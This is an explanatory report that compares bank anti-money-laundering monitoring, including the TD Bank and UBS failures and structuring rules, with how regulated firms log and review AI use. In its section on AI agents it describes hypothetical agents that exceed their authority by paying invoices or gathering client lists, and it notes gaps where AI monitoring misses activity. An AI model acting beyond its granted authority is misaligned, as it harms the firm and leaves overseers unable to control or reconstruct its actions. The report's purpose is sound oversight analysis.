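# What anti-money-laundering monitoring predicts for the monitoring of AI use in banks and other regulated industries

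## How banks monitor for money laundering, and how firms monitor AI use

Anti-money-laundering (AML) monitoring means checking payments and customers for signs that someone is disguising criminal money. Most countries legally require banks to do this and to report their suspicions to the state, and banks have built large automated systems for it over several decades. AI-use monitoring is much newer. Banks, brokers, insurers and hospitals are now building systems that log and check users' prompts, AI outputs and the actions of AI agents to find misuse.

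Banks' monitoring for money laundering and firms' monitoring of AI use follow similar steps. Software screens a very large number of mostly innocent events, people examine the few it flags, and somebody then decides whether to act against a customer or an employee. Enforcement orders, official statistics and research document how this has worked for payments. How much that record predicts about AI monitoring depends on how closely the two processes match at each step.

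### Money laundering and the duty to report it

Money laundering means making criminal proceeds look lawful. A drug seller may pay cash into several accounts in small amounts, pass the money through companies that exist only on paper, and end up with what appears to be a loan or a business profit. The US reporting rule for banks, in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, covers transactions meant to "hide or disguise" the ownership, nature, source, location or control of illegally obtained assets.

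Nobody knows how much money is laundered. The most quoted estimates range from 2% to 5% of world output a year, or roughly $800 billion to $2 trillion, according to *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021), a study based on 63 interviews with people in compliance, technology, regulation and law enforcement. The study also cites estimates suggesting that the authorities recover less than 1% of criminal proceeds.

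The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets the international standard. It asks banks to check that a customer's transactions are consistent with what they know about that customer, and to report promptly when they suspect that funds are the proceeds of crime. Redhead points out that the duty to report does not require banks to stop the transaction. National laws follow the standard closely. In a sample of 24 jurisdictions, more than 80% used suspicion as the test for requiring a report, and most of the rest used the lower test of "unusual" activity. Deadlines varied more. Banks had three days to report in Australia and Russia, and 30 in the United States, Canada and Mexico.

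The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) administers the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, the governing anti-money-laundering (AML) statute in the United States. FinCEN (2026) traces how Congress added to the Act. A 1992 law let the Treasury set minimum standards for AML programs, which became known as the four pillars: internal policies and controls, a designated compliance officer, continuing staff training, and an independent audit of the program. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made these programs mandatory. In 2016 FinCEN issued rules on customer due diligence, which many people call the fifth pillar. These rules require a firm to understand the purpose of each customer relationship, draw up a risk profile and keep monitoring against it. The program rules also apply to businesses other than banks, including casinos, insurers, brokers and dealers in precious metals.

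These requirements may change. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed what it called a fundamental reform of the program rules, and the Federal Reserve made a matching proposal in July. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described both as proposals in late October.

The reporting duty itself is short. A bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on a transaction, or a set of transactions, of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

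- the money comes from illegal activity, or the transaction is meant to disguise that it does;
- the transaction is designed to evade the Act's own requirements, for example by splitting a cash deposit to avoid a cash report;
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

Brokers have the same duty, but theirs also covers use of the firm to facilitate crime, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) against the broker UBS Financial Services.

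The SAR rule includes the words "has reason to suspect," so a bank can break it by failing to notice what it should have noticed. This is a large part of why banks bought monitoring software, though the rule does not mention software.

A bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) within 30 calendar days of first detecting the relevant facts, or within 60 if it has no suspect yet. If the laundering is still going on, it must also phone law enforcement immediately. It must keep the report and the supporting documents for five years. It may not tell the customer that a SAR exists, and the law protects it from liability for filing one.

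### One payment through the chain

Suppose a small furniture importer normally moves a few thousand dollars a week through its account. One day it receives $48,000 from an unfamiliar company abroad, and the next morning it sends $47,500 to a third country.

The bank's payment systems record both transfers and pass the records to a separate monitoring platform. According to Redhead, this data feed usually runs in daily, weekly or monthly batches, after the payments have gone through. So in most banks the importer's money has left before any software examines it. A small but growing number of financial technology firms monitor in real time and can hold a payment while someone investigates. The platform also needs information about the customer. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, recommends in its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part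 I* adding data such as device identifiers and internet addresses where the risk justifies it.

The platform then applies scenarios, which are rules that raise an alert (a flag for someone to review) when activity fits a set pattern and passes a threshold. Typical patterns include sudden use of cash, payments that circle back to their origin, and activity in a long-dormant account. One threshold at UBS Financial Services was the equivalent of $300,000 in foreign-currency wires within a month across all of a household's accounts. The firm later added scenarios for high-risk countries, suspicious wording in payment instructions, round-dollar amounts and money moving quickly between products. Some platforms also compare customers with their own past behaviour or with similar customers. Our importer would probably trigger a scenario for money that passes rapidly through an account.

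People then review the alerts, and large banks divide these reviewers into three levels. At the first, an analyst, often a recent graduate in an offshore office, closes the alerts that are obviously false. If the file shows that the importer had announced a new supplier and a large order, the analyst may well close the alert. At the second level, an investigator checks whether there are grounds for concern and may ask the customer or another bank for information. The third level has the most experienced investigators and the widest access to outside data. They can close the case, send it to the team that keeps customer files, or recommend a report to the officer responsible for filing.

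If the bank files a SAR, the report goes to the country's financial intelligence unit (FIU), the state body that receives such reports. In the United States this is FinCEN. Many other countries call a SAR a suspicious transaction report, or STR. The FIU distributes reports to police and prosecutors, who may use them to investigate, prosecute or try to recover assets. The bank rarely hears what happened to its report.

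A branch employee who finds the importer's story odd can also refer the case directly, without a software alert. The Wolfsberg Group suggests comparing reports that began this way with the alerts, to see what the scenarios missed. Banks also retune the scenarios, typically once to four times a year. One method is below-threshold testing, in which reviewers examine a sample of activity just under the alert threshold. If the bank had set its threshold at $50,000, the $48,000 would have raised no alert, but a test of this kind might have found it. In a look-back, often ordered by a regulator, a firm reviews activity that it did not monitor properly at the time. UBS Financial Services ran one after discovering that a coding error had undercounted customers' wires for about two years.

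Judging any monitoring system requires a few measures that are easy to confuse. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 payments are laundering and that the system raises 100 alerts, 8 of which concern laundering (the numbers are invented). The base rate, the share of all monitored events that are misconduct, is 0.1%. The detection rate, the share of misconduct that raises an alert, is 80%. The precision, the share of alerts that are misconduct, is 8%, and the remaining 92% is the false-positive share. The false-alarm rate, the share of innocent events that raise an alert, is 92 out of 9,990, or about 0.9%. The AML industry usually uses "false-positive rate" to mean the false-positive share, but a vendor could use it to mean the false-alarm rate and correctly quote 0.9% for a system that a bank correctly puts at 92%.

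Defensive filing means that a bank reports weakly suspicious activity to avoid a penalty for not reporting it. De-risking means that a bank closes or refuses accounts for a whole class of customers because monitoring those customers is costly or risky.

### What counts as AI misuse, and where firms look for it

AI misuse means using an AI system in or through a regulated firm in a way that breaks the law, the firm's rules or the provider's terms. The provider is the company that develops and supplies the model, and the deployer is the firm that uses it. The main kinds of misuse are leaks of confidential information, improper advice or communications, actions beyond someone's authority, and the use of a model to commit fraud or another crime.

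AI misuse is less clearly defined than money laundering. It ranges from careless pasting to organised fraud, whereas the SAR rule provides one legal test and a dollar amount. A payment record has an amount, a date and two parties, but a prompt is free text, and the same sentence may be harmless from one employee and a serious breach from another. AML monitoring mainly covers customers, although the Wolfsberg Group notes that it could extend to employees and vendors. Firms that monitor AI use usually start with their employees.

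**Staff using general assistants.** The best public description of what US brokers should log comes from FINRA, their self-regulatory body, which added generative AI as a new topic in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. According to the law firm Debevoise's briefing, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA encourages firms to log prompts and outputs, record which model version staff used and when, and have people regularly check the results for errors and bias. Supervisors and compliance staff would do most of the reviewing. Much of this is quality control. Logs kept for troubleshooting can help reconstruct misuse afterwards, but someone still has to search them for misconduct.

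The obvious misuse is pasting confidential data into a prompt, and one case is documented. CB Financial Services (2026), the parent of Community Bank in Pennsylvania, disclosed that the bank learned on May 5, 2026 of an internal incident involving customer information and an unauthorised AI application. Pape (2026) reported in *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach* that an employee had uploaded the data, and that the bank said it had contacted the vendor before a model could train on it. The data included names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin. The company judged the incident material on May 7 because of the volume and sensitivity of the data, and made it public on May 11. It did not disclose the number of customers or name the application.

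According to the bulletin, the employee was presumably just trying to work faster. If so, the employee had little in common with a launderer, who plans around the monitoring. But the tool was not approved. Unapproved AI use, meaning the use at work of AI tools that the firm has not authorised, usually leaves the firm with no prompt log to review.

Firms can block some AI use immediately. WSGR Data Advisor recommends data-loss-prevention tools, which scan outgoing material and block sensitive data from reaching unauthorised AI platforms. A firm can also withdraw a tool altogether. Crosman (2026), in *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude*, reported that the bank had cut off those employees from Anthropic's model two months after Goldman Sachs made a similar move. Such a block needs no alert or investigation, and it applies to everyone in the group regardless of what they have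 done.

**Systems that deal with customers.** A firm that runs its own chatbot can record both sides of every conversation, so monitoring should be more complete than for staff who can open another website. Brokers may be required to keep these records. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI*, explains that chatbot outputs may count as correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on audience and distribution, and that each category has its own review and retention requirements. The people who already supervise what human brokers write to clients will therefore probably review chatbot outputs too.

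The standard worry about chatbots is unsuitable advice, such as confidently recommending a single speculative fund to a retired customer who asks where to put her savings. There may be no wrongdoer in the ordinary sense, since neither the customer nor any employee intended it, but the firm is still responsible for the communication. In other cases the customer misuses the system, for instance by coaxing a chatbot into revealing someone else's account details. A filter can withhold an answer before the customer sees it or pass the conversation to a human, and in a bad case the firm can switch the chatbot off. A later review can only correct advice that the customer may already have followed.

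**AI agents acting in the firm's systems.** FINRA defines AI agents as systems that can autonomously perform and complete tasks on a user's behalf. Its 2026 report was its first to discuss them, and the risks it lists include agents that act without human validation or exceed the authority the user meant to give. Suppose an employee asks an agent to reconcile unpaid invoices, and the agent has access to the payment system and pays several of them, or an employee who is about to leave tells an agent to collect the firm's client list. In both cases, the useful record is a log of which systems the agent opened, what data it read and what it changed.

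Debevoise reports that FINRA encourages firms to track agents' actions and decisions, monitor their access to systems and data, and decide where a human must be involved. In the same guidance, FINRA warns that a long chain of steps can be hard to reconstruct, and therefore to review. Firms have a better chance of prevention with agents than in most of AML, because they can give an agent read-only access, require a person to approve each payment, or revoke the agent's credentials when something looks wrong. Any payment that does go out also enters the AML data feed, though that feed would normally show the transfer without the instruction behind it.

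**The provider's own checks.** An AI provider can see traffic from many customers, including people with no connection to any bank. If a fraudster uses an ordinary AI account to write hundreds of messages posing as a bank's security department, the bank has no log of it because none of it happened on the bank's systems, but the provider may have the prompts, outputs and account details. Providers generally run automated classifiers over their traffic, and staff review some of what the classifiers flag. Providers can also refuse a request or suspend an account immediately.

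AI providers also have a limited view. When a bank's employees reach a model through a corporate connection, the provider may see only the bank's account, not the individual user, and the contract may restrict what the provider stores or lets its staff read. The provider lacks context that the bank has, such as whether a file was confidential or a client was retired, so each holds only part of the evidence. At Community Bank, the deployer was the one to contact the vendor, after the data had already left.

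### How far AI-use monitoring is in place

Regulators are asking banks about their use of AI, which is some evidence that they expect firms to have answers. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that US bank examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations. By October, regulators in the United States and Europe were scrutinising banks' use of AI agents in particular, according to *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

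It is harder to establish what firms have built. FINRA's list only sets out things to consider, and Debevoise gives no figure for how many brokers keep prompt logs or how many people read them. Industry reporting suggests that practice is behind the guidance. Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, found that wealth management firms were using AI more than ever but few had adopted clear policies on human oversight. The same month, PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) described record-keeping, the first step in monitoring, as a problem that firms had yet to settle. None of these sources measures how well AI-use monitoring works or provides figures comparable to the alert and SAR figures that banks have collected for years.

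The table compares the two chains stage by stage, using US law as the example. If AI misuse involves a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more, the ordinary duty to file a SAR also applies.

| Stage | AML monitoring | AI-use monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Legal test | $5,000 or more, and "reason to suspect" | **No single counterpart**: various laws, firm rules and provider terms |
| Data feed | Payment and customer records, mostly in batches after the event | Logs of prompts, outputs and agents' actions; usually nothing from unapproved tools |
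| Immediate stop | **Little counterpart**: most banks review payments that have already gone | Blocked upload, withheld answer, refused permission, suspended account |
| Scenario and alert | Patterns with thresholds | Data-loss rules, content filters, limits on agents |
| First review and investigation | Three levels of analysts in large banks | Supervisors, compliance or security staff; provider's staff for its own checks |
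| Decision | Close, review the customer, or file | Close, discipline, restrict access, or repair the system |
| Report | Confidential SAR, generally within 30 days | **No general counterpart**: breach notices, and public disclosure of material incidents by listed companies |
| FIU | FinCEN | **No counterpart** |
| Police | Receive reports through the FIU | **No dedicated route**: a firm can report a crime directly |

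## Activity that monitoring systems never see

A payment that never reaches the monitoring platform cannot raise an alert, and nobody reviews it unless an employee happens to notice something odd. Several of the largest AML penalties were for gaps of this kind. Better detection scenarios or better analysts would not have helped, because the payments never reached them.

Coverage also limits the detection rate. If a system sees a quarter of the money moving through a bank, and launderers use all the bank's services evenly, the system would miss three quarters of the laundered money even if it caught all the laundering it saw. Launderers who learn which services are unmonitored will move even more money undetected. The bank will not see the problem in its usual statistics, since precision, alerts closed and reports filed all come from the activity it monitors.

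A firm may decide not to monitor some activity, as TD Bank did. It may intend to monitor the activity but lose the data before it reaches the monitoring system, as happened at UBS Financial Services. Or its staff may move to a channel that the firm does not record, as US regulators found when they looked at bankers' phones.

### TD Bank left most of its payments out

TD Bank, the US arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion and the tenth-largest bank in the United States, set up its monitoring software in 2008. FinCEN found that the bank had used the vendor's ready-made scenarios without considering whether they suited its own products. According to charges filed by the Department of Justice (2024), from about 2011 the bank's monitoring also excluded domestic ACH payments (the automated transfers that carry wages, benefits and bills between US banks), most checks, and transfers between accounts at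 the bank.

Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD Bank left 92% of its transactions, by number, unmonitored. There were more than 14.6 billion of these transactions, worth over $18.3 trillion. *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, the Department of Justice's summary of the case, gives the 92% beside the dollar figure, which is 74% of the total value. These figures imply that the average unmonitored transaction was about $1,250 and the average monitored one about $5,000.

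The bank was monitoring its larger payments, and that choice had some merit. Much of ACH consists of wages and household bills, and prosecutors acknowledged that the unmonitored activity included lower-risk transactions. But the bank had no analysis to support the choice and never systematically reviewed it. In 2012 it raised its own risk rating for domestic ACH to "medium", largely because nobody was monitoring it. Staff proposed monitoring scenarios to close the gap, and an executive rejected them. Another employee tried to close it in 2019 and again in 2020. When a regulator found the gap, the bank replied that it had historically rated ACH as low risk, but could not find any document showing this.

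Internal paperwork made the gap harder to see. A 2017 assessment correctly recorded "no active ACH monitoring" for domestic payments. Later assessments listed ACH as covered because the system did monitor international ACH payments, a small part of the total. FinCEN said the error occurred because nobody had ever mapped or tested which transaction types the system received. The system lacked the codes needed to monitor 98% of domestic ACH transactions.

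The bank learned the size of the problem while preparing to replace the software. One comparison in 2023 and early 2024 showed that the new system would cover another $220 billion of transactions a month, an increase of 123%. Executives saw at least four such presentations but did not introduce temporary controls or tell their regulators.

A bank can monitor a service in name only. In April 2017 TD Bank began offering Zelle, a service for sending money from person to person by phone. It screened no Zelle payments until 2020, when it added them to two scenarios built for wires. These flagged more than $10,000 coming in or $9,000 going out over five days, but Zelle users could not send more than $10,000 in any 30 days. Prosecutors concluded that the scenarios captured activity that "effectively could not occur through Zelle." The bank still told its examiners in 2021 that it had scenario-based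 monitoring of Zelle, which was literally true. Customers moved more than $75 billion through the service, almost all of it unmonitored.

In May 2021, an analyst looked at transactions that a TD Bank employee had manually referred for possible links to human trafficking. Many of the accounts had used Zelle and similar services, and no automated alert had flagged them. Later that year, AML managers still held back new monitoring scenarios, calling their development "regrettable spend" unless absolutely required.

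According to the Department of Justice, the bank added no new scenarios from 2014 to late 2022 and removed at least nine. FinCEN reports that it added a dozen between 2013 and 2015, so the two accounts conflict on the first couple of years but agree on the long gap afterwards. In about 2011 the bank had also switched off several scenarios for large cash transactions by businesses, intending to recalibrate them. They stayed off until late 2022, and during that time two laundering networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars. Below-threshold testing might have exposed other weaknesses, but from 2018 to 2022 the bank tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 scenarios, even though senior staff knew that prosecutors had just penalised U.S. Bank partly for stopping such tests.

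The gaps stayed open mostly because of cost. Senior executives at TD Bank expected every department to keep its budget flat from year to year, which they called a "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on its US AML work in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. Every new data feed brings alerts that someone must review, and the bank already had too few reviewers. In 2018, more than 70,000 alerts were waiting. When a senior executive questioned whether the program had adequate resources, the global head of AML responded in part by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor."

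This gave managers a reason to keep coverage narrow. Adding all the high-risk countries to the cash machine scenarios would have raised monthly alerts from those scenarios by more than 250%. Managers approved changes to country scenarios only if they would not increase the number of false positives. The bank later estimated that it would need almost three times as many AML staff to handle the volumes from its new system.

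Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million in total through accounts at TD Bank, and bank staff noticed some of the harm as it happened. In 2019 an internal team saw that customers were wiring money into TD accounts and withdrawing it from cash machines in Colombia, and recommended looking for employees who were helping them. Five employees were in fact taking bribes to open accounts. Withdrawals in Colombia rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021. Unmonitored payment types also contributed to the harm. In a property investment fraud that moved more than $300 million through the bank, nearly half of the roughly 3,000 suspicious transactions involved checks that the bank was not properly monitoring.

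TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024, the first national bank to admit conspiring to launder money. Four US authorities imposed penalties totaling $3.1 billion (ABA Banking Journal, 2024), including $1.3 billion from FinCEN (CFO Brew, *$3+ billion in penalties for TD Bank for money-laundering violations*, 2024). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also capped the bank's US assets at $434 billion and can force it to shrink by up to 7% for each year it fails to comply (ASIS International, *TD Bank Pled Guilty*). The cap may have hurt the bank more than the fine, since it limits growth until remediation is finished. Remediation was still under way in December 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank*, 2026).

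A bank can also leave activity unmonitored by misjudging where its risks lie. In October 2026 the OCC fined American Express National Bank $350 million. *OCC Fines American Express National Bank $350 Million Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026) reported that the bank had concentrated its risk assessment on its fairly small deposit business and paid too little attention to credit and charge cards, its main business. Over a decade, the bank failed to properly identify and report about $13 billion of suspected laundering through trade.

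### UBS lost the data on the way

UBS Financial Services, the Swiss bank's US brokerage, meant to monitor its customers' foreign-currency wires, but its software never captured the necessary details. FinCEN fined it $14.5 million in 2018, partly for this failure. For commodities accounts, the details missing since 2004 included the sender, the recipient and the countries involved. Ordinary brokerage accounts could hold only dollars, so the firm converted currency for customers who needed it. The software recorded the dollars leaving the account but not where they went or who received them, so a rule for high-risk countries could not flag these payments.

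UBS told FinCEN that it expected a new automated system by mid-2019. Within weeks it knew it would miss this date, but it did not tell FinCEN, and the system arrived in March 2021. Until then, UBS relied on a report that employees compiled by hand for the commodities accounts. They queried four systems in a dozen steps and pasted the results into an Excel file. In one run, nearly half the records had no valid account number. A senior executive insisted on monthly checks, but UBS produced the report quarterly at best and covered most of 2019 in two runs.

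The coding error that undercounted customers' wires was in this spreadsheet, and it suppressed alerts on hundreds of transactions. The report also sometimes included wires from other types of account by mistake, which should have prompted someone to ask whether anyone was monitoring those accounts. Instead, reviewers closed the alerts as "generated in error" or out of scope.

The new system had better scenarios and the wrong data. FinCEN describes several separate faults:

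- UBS connected it to a partial feed of foreign-currency wires when a complete end-of-day feed was available.
- The payments team changed a label from "FX RECEIVED" to "FX RCVD", and wires with the new label stopped reaching the system.
- The firm stored details of the other party separately, with no shared identifier, and matched them to wires by a complicated set of rules that could fail over something as small as a rounded exchange rate.

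When UBS first tried to measure the gap, using one month's data, it found that more than 5% of foreign-currency wires were missing entirely and about another 12% lacked some details of the other party. These shares are much smaller than TD Bank's, but they are also harder to notice, because a system that receives most of its data still produces alerts and seems to work. UBS reported monthly on the new model's performance without finding a problem. No group at the firm was responsible for tracing the data back to its source. The firm also lacked an exception queue, a basic feature that lists the records a system could not process, which would have shown that something was wrong.

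From the start of 2019 to mid-2023, UBS failed to properly monitor more than 61,500 wire transfers worth over $10.5 billion. It filed dozens of suspicious activity reports on hundreds of these transactions years late. In one case, so much time had passed that the bank could no longer establish who had sent the money.

FinCEN raised the penalty to $125 million in 2026, more than eight times the first one. UBS gets credit for $48 million paid to three other regulators, and FinCEN may waive up to $15 million to cover the cost of an independent review and the resulting improvements. According to FinCEN, the $125 million penalty was the largest of its kind against a broker, exceeding the $80 million that Canaccord Genuity had agreed to pay in March. It punished UBS's delay and silence as well as the faulty data, so the technical faults alone don't explain the increase. Merrill Lynch also left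 a known flaw in its parent's monitoring software uncorrected for years, and agreed in June 2026 to pay $7.5 million over missed SARs (InvestmentNews, *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine*, 2026).

### Staff who moved to their own phones

US brokers must keep their employees' business messages so that supervisors and examiners can read them, but many employees used WhatsApp or personal texts instead. In December 2021, J.P. Morgan's brokerage agreed to pay $200 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Managers who were supposed to enforce the policy had been texting too. In September 2022, the two regulators announced penalties of about $1.8 billion against a group of other large firms. The SEC fined 26 more firms a total of over $390 million in August 2024 and another 12 a total of over $63 million in January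 2025. These four rounds alone add up to more than $2.4 billion.

The regulators imposed penalties for the missing records and did not need to prove that any message concealed a crime. Nobody knows how much misconduct the messages contained. Most of these bankers were probably answering clients on the app the clients preferred, but someone with worse intentions can use the same gap in the records.

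Investigators measured the problem in the 2022 cases using messages that firms collected from the personal devices of a sample of bankers and traders. This method is useful because the firms' own archives could not have shown how many messages were missing.

### The same gaps in AI-use monitoring

The use of **unapproved tools** is the closest match to the messaging cases. An employee who finds the approved assistant slow, or who has none, can open a free one on a phone in seconds. In January 2026, Wolters Kluwer Health, which sells information and software to hospitals, published a survey of more than 500 health care workers and administrators. Nearly 20% said they had used an unauthorised AI tool, and more than 40% knew of colleagues who had. In a survey published in 2025 by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy.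 That survey covered 48,000 people in 47 countries and many industries, so it is only a rough guide to banks.

These figures depend on what people were willing to admit. They count users, so a nurse who once asked a chatbot to reword an email counts the same as one who pastes in patient notes every day. The number of people who know of colleagues using unapproved tools is an even weaker measure, since ten people may have the same colleague in mind. The surveys are good evidence that the gap exists in hospitals and other workplaces, but they do not measure the share of prompts that escape logging, which is the figure needed for a comparison with TD Bank's 92%.

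TD Bank's unmonitored payments were still recorded in its own ledgers, so the bank could review them once someone ordered a look-back. An employer has no such record when an employee makes unapproved use of AI through a personal account on a personal phone. Only the AI provider might have a copy of the prompts, and it has no particular reason to know where the user works.

**AI features inside other software** could produce a gap like the one at American Express. A firm that carefully logs its main chatbot may not log the meeting tool that writes summaries, the email program that drafts replies or the customer database that suggests what to offer next. Vendors can add such features to products that the firm approved years ago, and the firm will not have considered them in its original approval. As the Zelle case suggests, a firm could also route these features through an existing filter for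 outgoing email and report that it monitors them, even though the filter's rules hardly ever fit what people type into an AI tool.

TD Bank's reasons for keeping coverage narrow also apply to AI monitoring. If each new source of prompts adds alerts but the number of reviewers stays the same, managers will be tempted to leave the next source unmonitored. It is unknown whether firms are already doing this.

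**Agents** are likely to cause the kind of trouble UBS had. In the earlier example, an agent pays invoices that an employee only asked it to reconcile. The employee's request may be in the assistant's log, the agent's steps in another system, and the transfer in the bank's payment system. A reviewer needs all three records, and a way to connect them, to see that the agent exceeded its instructions. If the records share no identifier, someone will have to match them by time and amount, much as UBS matched wires to names, and some matches will fail. The problem is worse if the agent signs in with the employee's credentials, because the payment log will then show the employee making a payment they may know nothing about.

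A firm can solve this in advance by giving each agent its own account and attaching one reference number to the request and everything that follows from it. A single bank has much less control over the information it receives through a payment network that many banks share.

**Contracts that limit the provider's checks** have no close equivalent in the AML cases. OpenAI stated in its 2025 developer documentation that it normally kept content sent through its API for up to 30 days to look for abuse. It offered approved customers the option of keeping their content out of the abuse logs or not having it stored. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure OpenAI service similarly stated that approved customers could turn off the storage of prompts for abuse monitoring and the review of prompts by Microsoft staff.

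Firms have good reasons to ask a provider not to store or review their requests. A hospital does not want a technology company's employees reading patient notes, and every stored copy is another one that can leak. Microsoft's filters can still block a harmful request as it arrives, without keeping it. But an automatic check on a single request cannot detect a pattern that appears only over several weeks of requests, such as one user extracting client data a little at a time. The firms with the most sensitive data have the strongest reasons to switch off the provider's review. Once they do, only they can look for such patterns, and if they keep no log of their own, nobody has the records needed to do it.

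### What a firm can measure

A monitoring system cannot count what it does not receive, so a firm has to compare it with something outside it. UBS eventually compared its monitoring data with the source systems, and TD Bank compared its old system with the new one. Both could have done so years earlier. For AI use, the comparison depends on the gap:

| Gap | What to compare | What remains unknown |
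|---|---|---|
| AI features that nobody connected | A list of every AI feature in the firm's software, against the sources that feed the log | Features that vendors have added since the last check |
| Records lost on the way | The number of requests on the provider's bill, against the number in the log; also test prompts sent through each route | Records that arrive with important fields missing, unless the firm checks the fields too |
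| Agents' actions | A sample of payments or changed files, traced back to the original request | Actions that the agent performed under an employee's name |
| Unapproved tools on work devices | Network records of visits to AI sites, against the list of approved tools | Usually what the employee typed |
| Unapproved tools on personal devices | Anonymous surveys, or a sample of devices where the law allows it | Most of the content, and how much use people conceal |
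| The provider's review | The contract and account settings for each AI service | What a review would have found |

Comparing the log with the provider's bill is probably the easiest place to start. If the provider bills a bank for 1,000,000 requests in a month and the log holds 940,000, the bank knows that 6% are missing and can look for a pattern by department, application or date. It should repeat the check whenever somebody changes the software, since at UBS a changed label was enough to make monitoring miss wire transfers. The check doesn't cover personal accounts, because the employer gets no bill for them.

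## How rules raise alerts, and why most alerts are false

When a payment reaches the monitoring platform, a scenario determines whether anyone looks at it. Most scenarios are simple rules about amounts, dates and places, and most of the customers they flag have done nothing wrong. This is partly because the rules are crude, but also because launderers are a tiny fraction of a bank's customers, so even a small error rate among everyone else produces more alerts than the launderers do. The same will happen with AI prompts wherever misuse is rare.

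### Cash deposits just under $10,000

US banks must file a currency transaction report (CTR) when a customer pays in or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. The report is routine and implies no suspicion. A bank must add together the day's cash transactions at all its domestic branches if it knows that they are by or for the same person, according to *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, in the examiners' manual of the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a joint body of the US banking regulators. Splitting a $28,000 deposit between three branches on the same day therefore doesn't avoid a CTR, but deposits of $9,500 on Monday, $9,200 on Thursday and $9,300 the following Tuesday produce no CTR.

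Splitting cash transactions to avoid the report is a crime called structuring. FFIEC's *Appendix G* gives the legal definition, which covers cash transactions of any amount, at one or more institutions and on one or more days, "for the purpose of evading" the report. The definition does not mention where the money came from, so a trader who splits legally earned cash to avoid the paperwork also breaks the law. Structuring is among the crimes that banks most often report in SARs.

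A bank might look for structuring with a scenario that raises an alert when a customer makes three or more cash deposits of between $7,000 and $10,000 within 15 days. The combination is invented, but its parts resemble sample filters in the FFIEC manual. One filter picks out cash transactions of $7,000 to $10,000, and another looks for deposits of about $3,000 that add up to about $30,000 in 15 days.

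The rule takes four inputs: the customer's identity, the amount, the date, and whether the deposit was in cash. It outputs an alert with a name and a list of deposits. The customers below are also invented.

| Customer | Cash deposits within 15 days | Alert? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier for a drug seller | $9,500, $9,200, $9,300 | Yes | Structuring criminal cash |
| Restaurant | $8,200, $7,900, $8,400 | Yes | Weekend takings |
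| Shop | $9,000, four times | Yes | Its insurance covers only $10,000 of cash on the premises |
| Landscaper | $9,800, $9,600, $9,900 | Yes | Honest income, split to avoid the paperwork |
| Student | $9,900, once | No | Sold a car |
| Second courier | $6,500, five times | No | Structuring criminal cash in smaller amounts |

Only one of the four alerts concerns criminal money. The landscaper has committed an offence but is not laundering anything, so the precision is 25% or 50%, depending on whether the bank counts that offence as a hit.

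The rule produces false alerts because it measures amounts and dates, while the offence depends on intention. *Appendix G* warns bank staff not to assume structuring when a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (October 2025) is firmer. It states that transactions near $10,000 do not by themselves require a SAR, and that a bank must report only if it has reason to suspect an attempt to evade the CTR. Banks may still use automated rules to find such transactions, but an analyst then has to infer the purpose from other evidence, such as whether this kind of business takes much cash, or whether the customer reduced a deposit after a teller mentioned the CTR.

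Launderers adapt to avoid the rules. *Appendix G* describes customers who use cash to buy money orders or official checks, or who divide the money before it gets to the bank. Those who mix criminal cash with the takings of a real business may not need to structure their deposits at all. A bank can widen its rules to catch them, but a filter for repeated $3,000 deposits will also flag many cafés and car washes. An honest restaurant keeps depositing its weekend takings as before, because its owner has no reason to avoid the rule. As guilty customers move out of the pattern and honest ones stay in it, the share of true alerts falls even if the bank leaves its settings unchanged.

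A bank can also set a filter's threshold in the wrong place. The FFIEC manual gives the example of a structuring filter that responds only to daily cash above $10,000, which misses the usual technique of staying slightly below that amount. For examiners' own tests, FFIEC's *Appendix O* suggests requesting a report of all cash transactions of $7,000 or more, which includes those just under $10,000.

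The $10,000 reporting threshold has not changed in more than 50 years, and inflation has brought more and more ordinary business close to it. *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape* (Office of Senator Kennedy, 2025) describes a bill that would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it every five years. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was working on higher thresholds that would account for how long a bank has known the customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The length of the relationship would be a useful input, since ten years of similar deposits make the restaurant's pattern much less strange. If the threshold changes, banks will have to adjust their structuring scenarios to match.

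### Setting the threshold and testing below it

To set thresholds such as $7,000, three deposits and 15 days, banks usually start from an assessment of their own risks and from known laundering patterns, then run a draft scenario on past transactions to see how many alerts it would have raised. They adjust the numbers until coverage and workload both seem acceptable. Redhead found that this process, which one specialist with long experience called "a shot in the dark", has no agreed right answer, largely because the authorities give banks little guidance on what laundering looks like in payment data.

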